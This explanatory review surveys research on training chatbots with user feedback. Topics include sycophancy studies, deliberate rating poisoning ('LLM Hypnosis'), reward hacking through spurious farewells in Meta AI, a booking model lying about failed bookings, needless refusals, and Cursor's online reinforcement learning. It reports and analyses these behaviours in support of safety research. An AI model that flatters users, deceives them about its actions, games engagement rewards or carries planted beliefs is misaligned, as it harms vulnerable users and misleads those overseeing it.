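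The original model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised that figure by three to four points, and training without such users did not change it. The figure also rose when the reward was a model's rating of the whole dialogue, made without access to the user's goal or the emotion score.

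The trained models had not lost the ability to recognise fault. Zhang and colleagues separated that ability from general leniency with two measures from signal-detection theory. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, F the share of at-fault posters, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

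Discrimination, d′, is higher when the model treats the two groups more differently, and the criterion, c, is lower when the model endorses more readily. The original model had H = 61% and F = 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.07. A model with H = 76% and F = 50% would have the same d′, but its c would be about −0.35. As the share of validation-seekers rose to half, the criterion fell and discrimination stayed level or rose slightly, roughly as in this example.

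Asking for honesty made little difference. The rise for at-fault posters was 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 when they didn't.

When the simulated users stated their goal during training, the model mostly targeted its validation at those who wanted it, similar to the targeting in the experiments of Williams and colleagues. It endorsed at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did. Later work therefore confirms targeting, but only when the model can identify whom to target. When it can't, it gives everyone more validation, including people who want criticism.

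Zhang and colleagues also examined empathetic models that other teams had released. Five of the six usable models were more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Before testing, the researchers had predicted this effect for two particular models, but only one showed it. The released models also differ from their base models in training data and method, so the comparison can't show whether the mix of users caused the effect.

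### Why the remedies and tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to protect their model by adding two public safety datasets, made up of judgements about helpful and harmless answers, to every training round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Outside data worked better in the two-type example, where a 50% share kept flattery close to its original level, but those outside answers covered the same kind of prompt. General safety data probably contain few conversations with a dependent user who wants permission to gamble, so a model can learn from them and still treat that user badly.

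The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, though none was clearly best. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, which the filter was worse at catching. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that got through.

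Filtering was essential to the gains of Jin and colleagues but did poorly here, which may be because the training was repeated. In a single round, a filter removes bad examples from data that hasn't been adapted to it. Over many rounds with ratings as the reward, whatever gets past the filter and pleases users becomes more common, including harmful behaviour that the filter can't recognise.

Penalising endorsement directly was no more dependable. Zhang and colleagues tried several penalties, and the same penalty could remove the unwanted endorsement in one training run and leave it in another. They did not test the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed.

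When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their harmful models, they often found no change from the original model. When 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference, as one would expect if they contain nothing that resembles those users. Adding safety data to the training improved some scores without making the model much safer in therapy conversations.

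Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with different tests. Their retrained Qwen models scored within about four percentage points of the original on one set of sycophancy questions, but their rate of endorsing posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. Another test counted warm replies as validating even when they included criticism of what the poster had done, so it measured kindness more than endorsement.

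### What a few raters can change

Susceptible users influence a model without meaning to, but others may do it deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user who can only write prompts and vote on answers can change what a model tells everybody. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. A few hundred malicious ratings, mixed with ordinary preference data, led the trained model to state invented facts, spread false financial news or write insecure code.

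These results suggest that preference training can change what a model presents as fact, although developers have often assumed that it mostly affects tone and style. Both KTO and DPO were vulnerable. The changes hardly affected the model's score on a test of general knowledge, so routine checks of its abilities would not have revealed them.

The experiments used simulated feedback records, not any company's live system. In one main set of runs, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10%) were malicious, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular chatbot. However, Hillel and colleagues cite research indicating that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a larger pool would offer less protection than it seems to. Limits per user help only if they are strict. OpenAI allowed each user to contribute up to 200 prompts to InstructGPT, the same as the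 number of malicious examples in these runs.

### Repeating the training

If every round of selection favors the same trait, that trait should grow stronger each time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested when this happens. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave small open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, a superstitious belief in luck and contempt for humanity, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points over the starting model as amplification.

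With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly persisted or faded. One model's belief in luck grew when the first training set had 24 examples and nearly vanished when it had 26. In a variant with free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. Nobody selected the outputs, so the theory predicts roughly these results.

The results were different with DPO, where the training always favoured the latest model's answers over the original model's, as if users liked every new version better. Traits such as superstition often grew to an extreme when each round continued from the previous weights, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. Roe and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how long a company keeps training the same weights.

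Williams and colleagues also continued each round from the previous weights, so restarting from the original model might have weakened the harmful behaviour. But the cause would have remained, because the simulated users would still have rewarded the same answers. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, amplification also made sentences short and repetitive, and one model ended up producing little except lucky emojis. Real users would presumably stop rewarding a chatbot well before its output got that bad.

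Repeated retraining can also improve a model when the selection rule checks the right thing. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), models attempted planning problems and were then trained only on the plans that worked, together with successful plans from earlier generations. Their planning improved significantly. The paper also warns that when users do the selecting, their choices act as a reward that no one has written down and that may be hard to control.

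### Beliefs that return to their owners

Feedback may also change users' opinions. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that a model learns people's opinions, strengthens them by repeating them with apparent authority, and then learns the strengthened opinions. People treat the model as an independent source even though its answers already include their own views, so they count the same evidence twice.

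In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one model all try to estimate the same quantity. The model gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so the condition isn't guaranteed to hold for millions of users.

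The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each holding an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy acted as an authority that read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the others then revised their opinions. On all four questions tested, the group moved close to one extreme. No weights changed, so the simulation shows the effects of repeated conversation rather than retraining. The researchers also told the copies how much to trust the authority, which partly determined the outcome.

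Qiu and colleagues also analyzed logs of real users' conversations from WildChat. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages and looked for abrupt changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer GPT version. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could examine. Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

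Even a clear drop would not be enough to identify its cause. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of these differences could change what people write to it. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

The most alarming results come from simulated users, who may not behave like people. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and users who take up a harmful activity enjoy it and rate the chatbot well. Their simulated users also rate every answer, whereas real users seldom give feedback. Such complete and consistent feedback probably makes models learn bad habits faster.

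Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real users needs to resemble their simulated ones for a model to learn harmful behaviour. Their argument is strong for therapy talk, where they tested a case in which only 2% of users were vulnerable. Anthropic's finding that users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations makes such a minority plausible. The argument is weaker for action advice, where they didn't test small shares and only suggest that the model could find the users most likely to enjoy the harmful choice. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on the judgements of human annotators learned to mislead those annotators about facts and code. They argue that annotators should be harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about them.

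*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best test of the objection so far. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO on ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries had given to various chatbots. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a separate representation of each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to both versions and to two models without this training, not knowing which was which, and preferred the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning had also made the model more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Real people's ratings therefore produced some of the changes that the simulations predict, though these changes were far milder than encouraging theft.

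Surprisingly, the version adapted to individuals did only slightly better than the one trained on pooled ratings, perhaps because each person had supplied only about 46 ratings on average. This is some reason to doubt that companies can easily tailor a model's weights to one person's weaknesses. It is weaker evidence against their targeting a recognisable group, because they could combine the ratings of everyone in it.

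Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real ones, but they were much worse at predicting a person's individual judgements than that person's own repeated judgements were. They also chose different topics from the real participants, were more alike, and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. Simulation therefore seems less reliable for the unusual minority on whom the targeting result depends than for the average user.

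The error could go in either direction. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, some people who noticed flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. The simulated users of Williams and colleagues could end a conversation early, but they could not give up on the chatbot for good. If real users who dislike flattery leave, their complaints disappear from the ratings, and the next round of training depends more on ratings from those who enjoy it. Simulations may also understate attachment that takes months to form, since most of the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations increase the harm.

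*UserRL* (2025) reports that models trained with simulated users also became more effective and efficient with real users in some evaluations. It is difficult to test ethically whether harmful habits also carry over to real users, because researchers would have to release a worsening model to vulnerable people and collect their ratings. Companies can already observe milder effects, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta, where each new version of the character model generated millions of interactions with real users.

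## Live trials of training on user reactions at Meta

Two research teams at Meta trained chatbots on the behavior of the company's users and then tested them on the public. Han and colleagues added one reward, a prediction of heart reactions, to the training of Meta AI and measured what changed. Nie and colleagues built the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using conversations with each version to help train the next. The first study isolates the effect of a single reward but covers only one round of training and release. The second covers many rounds, but so much else changed along the way that individual causes are harder to identify.

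### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction because it correlated with retention: users who left hearts were more likely to keep coming back. This correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts brings users back, because people who like a chatbot will both leave hearts and return. The researchers measured their published results in hearts, and they list retention among the signals they would like to use in future.

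The reward model was trained on a sample with far more hearts than ordinary traffic. Given two later messages, one with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier candidate models' responses to 10,000 real prompts. The scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts that each candidate had produced in its A/B test, so Meta could estimate a model's effect on hearts before releasing it. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

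Users heart a single answer without comparing it to a second one, so the researchers tested how much accuracy a reward model loses without paired comparisons. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad depending on whether it had been the preferred one. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. However, this random selection gives every kind of prompt about as many good labels as bad ones, while real hearts are far more common in some kinds of conversation than in others. The test therefore left out this imbalance, which is the main difficulty in learning from hearts.

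For the live trial, Han and colleagues compared a baseline with two versions that gave the heart prediction a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 and left the weights for helpfulness and safety unchanged. Each version answered a million prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
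| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts and the most aggressive version about 1,280. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The smaller gain is less certain, since its 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but someone who likes leaving hearts may leave several in one conversation, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

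The aggressive version scored 0.25 points lower than the baseline on helpfulness. This is a drop of about 16%, but the percentage is less informative than the gap in points because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. If the helpfulness model follows the usual formula for paired comparisons, a judge would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Users of the aggressive version therefore got somewhat less help, but more of them rewarded its warmer manner.

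Han and colleagues found that the training made replies more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but barely changed their length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the same uses that had supplied the most hearts for training. The experiment stopped before the company collected a second batch of hearts from the new model, but these uses would presumably have made up an even larger share of it.

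### Where the farewells came from

The rise in goodbyes came from users' habit of leaving a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. A reward model given only the text and the label can't distinguish words that made a conversation pleasant from words, like these goodbyes, that merely accompanied it.

The language model then learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. Han and colleagues print a high-scoring reply in which the assistant answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. In another conversation, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive version says goodbye after each message. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user said that her day was going badly, the higher-scoring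 reply left out the closing question about what was on her mind and pointed to outside resources.

The size of the increase fits what repeated selection would produce fairly well. Keeping farewells for training at twice the rate of other messages would double their odds in each round. Starting from 0.72%, their share would reach 1.4% after one round and 2.8% after two, which is the aggressive version's rate. The match is partly luck, because the researchers ran one round of reinforcement learning rather than two rounds of selection, but it shows that a modest difference in clicking habits is enough to produce the effect.

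The additional goodbyes account for very little of the 28% rise in hearts, though. Even if they kept attracting hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone, which is much harder to notice in the transcripts than the absurd goodbyes.

Han and colleagues classed the version with the smaller weight as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its goodbyes turn after turn. But its use of "bye" had almost tripled and it asked half as many follow-up questions, so the underlying habit was already there.

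Different user signals can lead a chatbot to ask more questions or fewer. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot's messages for how likely the user was to reply, the chatbot asked more questions, because questions get replies. Training Meta AI on heart reactions made it ask fewer, because people leave hearts when they have finished. Neither result shows how many questions are useful to the person asking for help.

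The researchers limited the problem by trying several weights, but adding rewards together still lets a gain on one offset a loss on another. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for predicted affection, for example, seven extra points of affection make up for three lost points of helpfulness. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, a stricter method that counts the heart reward only when an answer is already helpful enough. A goodbye in reply to a greeting would then earn no heart reward, while a goodbye to someone who was leaving still could.

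### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

The team behind the characters built its first seven versions between January and July 2024. It relied mostly on staff and other internal testers, but tried three of the versions in small trials with random users. The public's conversations began to feed into new versions only with the launch in July 2024. Eight more versions followed by spring 2025, usually three to six weeks apart.

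Each round began with a filtered sample of recent conversations, subject to the quotas for opening turns and characters. No character could account for more than 3% of the sample. If a celebrity character drew 20% of all traffic, each of its conversations would be about an eighth as likely to be sampled as a conversation with another character. A character that becomes popular in one round therefore can't dominate the next round's training data. But hundreds of romantic characters could each stay below 3% and still dominate the sample together.

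Something similar did happen at a later step, when choosing prompts with low reward scores brought in about four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The replacement rule favours prompts whose answers vary widely in score. This suits reinforcement learning methods that compare answers to the same prompt, because the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same score. One weakness of the new rule is that scores can also vary widely where the reward model is erratic.

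The team then used rejection sampling, picking the most suitable of several models to answer each prompt. The pool included models with 405 billion weights, which Meta didn't offer to the public because they are costly to run. The released model, with 70 billion weights, therefore learned partly by imitating a larger model's answers to prompts from the smaller model's users. The larger model could supply kinds of answer that the smaller one seldom gave, whereas in the simple theory of repeated selection, a model can only reweight what it already produces.

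The new version started again from Llama 3.1 and was trained on these replies, along with safety examples, tool-use examples and some of Llama's original training data. A small round of direct preference optimisation fixed urgent safety and style problems. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to be more engaging, with a penalty for moving away from a reference, which was a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints. Because the reference changed along with the model, the model could move further in total than it could with a fixed reference and the same penalty.

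Finally, the team ran the seven-day A/B test. The table shows the estimated change in engagement when each version after the launch reached the public. The last two columns, one based on user traffic and the other on internal conversations, show how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to its predecessor's. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal |
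|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

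Five of the eight versions clearly raised breadth, which is how regularly people use the characters, and five clearly raised depth, which is how active those users are. This is good evidence that the whole process increased use, but weaker evidence that training on conversations did, because two of the versions also added image features. Version 9 introduced images on request, which by themselves raised breadth by 1.7%. In version 10 the characters began sending images unprompted, which the team credits as the main source of a further 2.1% rise. These figures are about as large as the two versions' entire gains in breadth.

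### Why recent conversations worked better

In one A/B test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% greater depth than one trained on older prompts. This test isolates the effect of the training data much better, because both models started from the same checkpoint.

During reinforcement learning, the model receives a fixed, partly finished conversation and writes only the next reply, so every earlier reply comes from whichever model the user was talking to. If an old version tended to answer in long lists, a model trained on its logs would practise continuing conversations full of lists, which it would seldom meet after release. Recent logs avoid this mismatch. Nie and colleagues compare the training to climbing a hill whose shape they know only near where they stand, so they want to take new measurements after every few steps.

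Newer prompts also come from current users talking to current characters with current features, and any of these might explain part of the gain. Collecting prompts in the same week from both arms of an A/B test would help separate these explanations, because the users and features would be alike and only the model would differ.

### How quickly the reward models went out of date

Fresh data mattered even more for the reward models than for the characters. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models, each on all the annotators' judgements up to a certain month, and tested each on every month's batch. The figures show the percentage of pairs from fixed conversations in which the reward model picked the answer the annotator preferred.

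| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

In interactive chats, where annotators talked to the models and chose a reply at each turn, the reward model's accuracy on later batches was close to chance. A team that kept using September's reward model in November would have been training its characters largely on noise, plus whatever fixed habits that reward model scored highly.

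The drift in the table seems more likely to come from new kinds of answers in each batch, written by new versions of the characters, than from changes in people's tastes. The older reward models had probably learned to rank only the kinds of answers they had seen. September's reward model lost most of its accuracy at once and then stayed level, whereas a steady change in tastes should have made it worse every month. The December model did well on all four batches, which would have been difficult if annotators had begun to prefer what they used to reject. Nie and colleagues similarly conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct patterns of preference.

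Disagreement among people limits all these scores. In a separate test with three annotators per pair, an untrained reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time, and training barely improved this. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71%. A team that looked only at single judgements might have concluded that its reward model had learned nothing.

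### Version 12

Before version 12 was released, the reward model based on user traffic scored its replies higher than version 11's in 70.7% of cases, the highest win rate in the series. After release, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%.

On the internal score, by contrast, version 12 had won only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had overfitted the user-traffic reward model, meaning that the characters had learned to produce answers that this model overrated because it had been trained on few like them. The team set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and began to treat a wide gap between the two scores as a warning.

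The figures support checking the gap between the scores better than they support a strict ceiling. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limits, but their own appendix puts version 14 at 68.1% on user traffic, and that version brought the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and raised depth by 18%. A strict ceiling would have held back two of the most successful releases. The gap between the scores does single out version 12, at 27 percentage points, while the next largest is version 14's, at about 11. A plausible reason is that two reward models trained on different conversations are unlikely to overrate the same strange answers.

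With only one failure, however, almost any unusual feature of version 12 would appear to predict it. The failure was also small. The confidence interval for the loss of depth runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so it only just excludes no change. The clearer problem is that a reward model had predicted a large improvement and users showed no sign of one.

### What thumbs-up and continuation signals got wrong

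The same team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation. These models' scores agreed well with the ordinary reward model's, and they rose from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 then did worse with the public. Both kinds of model probably had the same error, so their agreement was weaker evidence of improvement than it had seemed.

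Nie and colleagues found several biases in these signals. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the answer that followed, so a model trained on the clicks preferred long answers over clarifying questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible. Thumbs-up clicks also clustered at the end of conversations, among thanks and wishes for a good night. The researchers connect this bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT. The same pattern was behind the farewells in Meta AI. Since a different team found it in a different product with a thumbs-up button, it is unlikely to be specific to heart reactions.

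Other biases came from the surrounding conversation. As with hearts, a model could predict reactions partly from the kind of use, such as romantic role-play or image generation. It also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. A user who has been delighted for ten minutes will probably approve of the next reply whatever it contains, and that reply then gets a positive label because of what came before it.

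The team uses these predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies during rejection sampling, having decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning. User reactions therefore still influence the characters, but only by affecting which replies are selected from those a model has already written. Reinforcement learning against the same scores can gradually teach the model to write new kinds of replies that the scores overrate.

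Slingshot AI later found support for this distinction with its mental-health chatbot, Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) built a reward from 26 predicted user behaviours, including expressing insight, complaining and returning on a later day. In tests with simulated users, choosing the reply with the highest reward out of eight led users to express more insight and disengage less. Reinforcement learning on the same reward lengthened the chatbot's replies from 116 to 253 words, while insight fell and disengagement rose.

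Zhu and colleagues' results on single signals also resemble Meta's experience. Rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted retention. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people revealing less rather than feeling better. A company that tracked only retention and signs of distress would have concluded that both had improved.

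### Tracking habits of style

Nie and colleagues track what they call artifact features, such as reply length, the number of emojis, or whether a reply contains a stock phrase like "I feel like". They compare these features between preferred and rejected answers, and between the replies that rejection sampling keeps and discards. They also measure the model's output after each stage of training.

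These comparisons apply the covariance rule that a trait grows when selected answers have more of it than the rest. Suppose a company keeps one reply in four, and emojis appear in 30% of the kept replies and 20% of the discarded ones. Emojis then appear in 22.5% of all replies, and a model that imitates the kept ones will move towards 30%. The company can predict this increase before training and rebalance the data.

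Emoji use more than doubled in the emoji experiment even though the reward model's input contained no emojis, so the team decided to check the prompts too. It wrote a program to remove overused phrases and repair broken formatting, both in the examples for imitation and in the conversation histories used for reinforcement learning. The phrases included "OMG", which had appeared in about 4% of replies, and "mind blown", in about 3%. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%. This gives some support to the idea that models copy habits from earlier in the conversation, but the program also cleaned the imitation examples, so cleaning the histories may explain only part of the drop.

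Such a list can include only habits that somebody has thought of. The same process that spreads emoji could also make models increasingly reluctant to tell users that they are wrong, a change that is harder to count.

### How far the process corrects itself

Nie and colleagues argue that the loop is self-correcting. They write that individual versions sometimes got worse on one measure, but the problem faded within a few more rounds as long as the team was monitoring it. For example, needless refusals in internal tests rose from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5, and had fallen to about 15% by version 15.

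The characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English replies higher. The team collected examples of the failure from live traffic, along with extra preference pairs to retrain the reward model, and failures on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Without this correction, Hindi speakers could have switched to English or left, and the apparent demand for Hindi in the logs could have kept shrinking, as in the Welsh example. The team avoided this because it treated the English replies as a fault rather than as a sign of what users wanted.

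The evidence on emojis is less consistent. The paper's main text describes the sharp rise in their use around versions 11 and 12 and its correction. But the appendix puts the share of replies with emojis at about 16% and 17% for those versions, well below the 28% for version 1, and gives no figures for later ones. The two accounts may be based on different test prompts, but readers can't confirm the correction from the published numbers.

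The characters' coding got worse and did not recover, with their score on a standard set of short Python problems falling from 70% in version 8 to 56% in version 14. The team may have been right not to care, since few people ask a fictional character for code. Still, the decline shows that correction depends on people, who in each successful case noticed a change, decided it was bad and altered the data. "Self-correcting" fairly describes that team's work, but a loop without such people would have no mechanism for reversing changes that users rewarded.

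Meta's process uses engagement as both the training target and the final test. Annotators judge how engaging a reply is, reinforcement learning raises the predicted engagement, and the A/B test measures engagement. The test caught version 12 because that version failed to engage people. A version that made some users dependent on it would probably have scored well. Safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, take place between training and release. They may catch replies that are harmful by themselves, but they are less suited to catching a pattern in which each reply is harmless and the effect builds up over months.

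The rest of the monitoring doesn't fill this gap. It covers tone, formatting, refusals and obedience to instructions, but none of the main measures that Nie and colleagues list tests whether a character agrees with a user who is wrong. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which they count as an improvement. It may well be one, but the share would also rise if the characters had become more flattering.

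Seven days is a short time to judge a companion. Suppose a new version immediately makes people 5% more active but also causes 1% of them to quit each week. After the first week, total activity is still up by about 4%, so the version passes its test. After three months, activity is down by 8%. The next version is compared with this one rather than with the product from a year earlier, so a slow loss could continue through several successful tests in a row.

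Nie and colleagues report no outcomes for the users themselves, such as loneliness or wellbeing, and research on similar products suggests that engagement is a poor substitute for measuring them. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service much like Meta's, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. Statistically, less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of that link. The associations were small. Later use and later wellbeing were measured in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to use the characters more, rather than resulting from that use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't answer the second survey.

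Randomised studies report less negative results but give little reason to equate use with benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effect on loneliness or social health after 21 days, compared with playing word games. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran trials with 3,534 people and varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot's behaviour was. After four weeks they found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, although participants showed signs of continuing to want the chatbot even as their enjoyment of it lagged behind. However, the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness, and a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot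 improved students' wellbeing.

These studies make it plausible that a version of Meta's characters could win its A/B test while doing people no good, and the company couldn't tell from the test. They don't show that the characters harmed users on average. It is possible to run a longer trial that measures more outcomes. Zhu and colleagues tested their chatbot for three weeks on about 6,700 users per version, and the share of users who came back after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher for the new version. Signs of insight and positive feeling in their messages also rose, but so did agreement with the chatbot, which could mean either trust or sycophancy. The researchers judged a depression questionnaire impractical at that scale, so even a mental-health company relied mostly on whether people returned and what they typed.

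Meta has also changed its characters for reasons largely unrelated to the loop. In January 2026, a week before a trial over its apps' harms to children, the company announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters until an updated version was ready, according to The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. Ranking versions by engagement in an A/B test could never have led to that decision, because removing access reduces the affected users' engagement to zero.

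## Coding assistants trained on accepted and rejected suggestions

Programmers soon learn whether a suggested line of code works, so coding assistants give companies a signal that tracks usefulness more closely than the heart reactions and engagement that Meta measured. The signal is also more complete, because a programmer has to accept or pass over every suggestion her editor shows, so the few users who like giving feedback can't dominate the data.

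The most detailed public accounts come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the coding assistant Copilot. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and their posts give percentage improvements without sample sizes or margins of error.

### How a reward sets a threshold

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the edit, and she can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) treats acceptance as success. But wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

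They illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. In general, a reward of a and a penalty of b set the threshold at b/(a + b). Tripling the penalty to 0.75 would raise the threshold to 50%, but doubling both numbers would leave it unchanged. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, but the post doesn't give the formula.

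The best threshold depends on the programmer's time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived that a suggestion is worth showing if

p > (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the accepted suggestion).

If a suggestion takes two seconds to check and accepting it saves eight, it is worth showing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. For a long function that takes 30 seconds to check and saves 60, the threshold is 50%. A single threshold would therefore show too many long suggestions or too few short ones, which may be why the reward Cursor actually uses depends on size. The researchers could barely predict how long people take to check a suggestion, so they predicted only whether people would accept it.

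### Tab's two-hour loop

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. Each update follows the average of

∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a),

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely. The average is correct only for actions by the model in training. After each update, the reactions already collected belong to an outdated model, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh ones. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, compared with the three to six weeks that usually separated Meta's character models.

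The model gets a reward of zero when it shows no suggestion, so in this simple version those cases contribute nothing to the update. A model that stops making suggestions for some kind of code therefore gets hardly any new evidence about it, much as Welsh disappeared from the logs in the earlier example. Policy gradient methods rely on some randomness to keep trying neglected options, but Cursor doesn't say how much randomness it allows.

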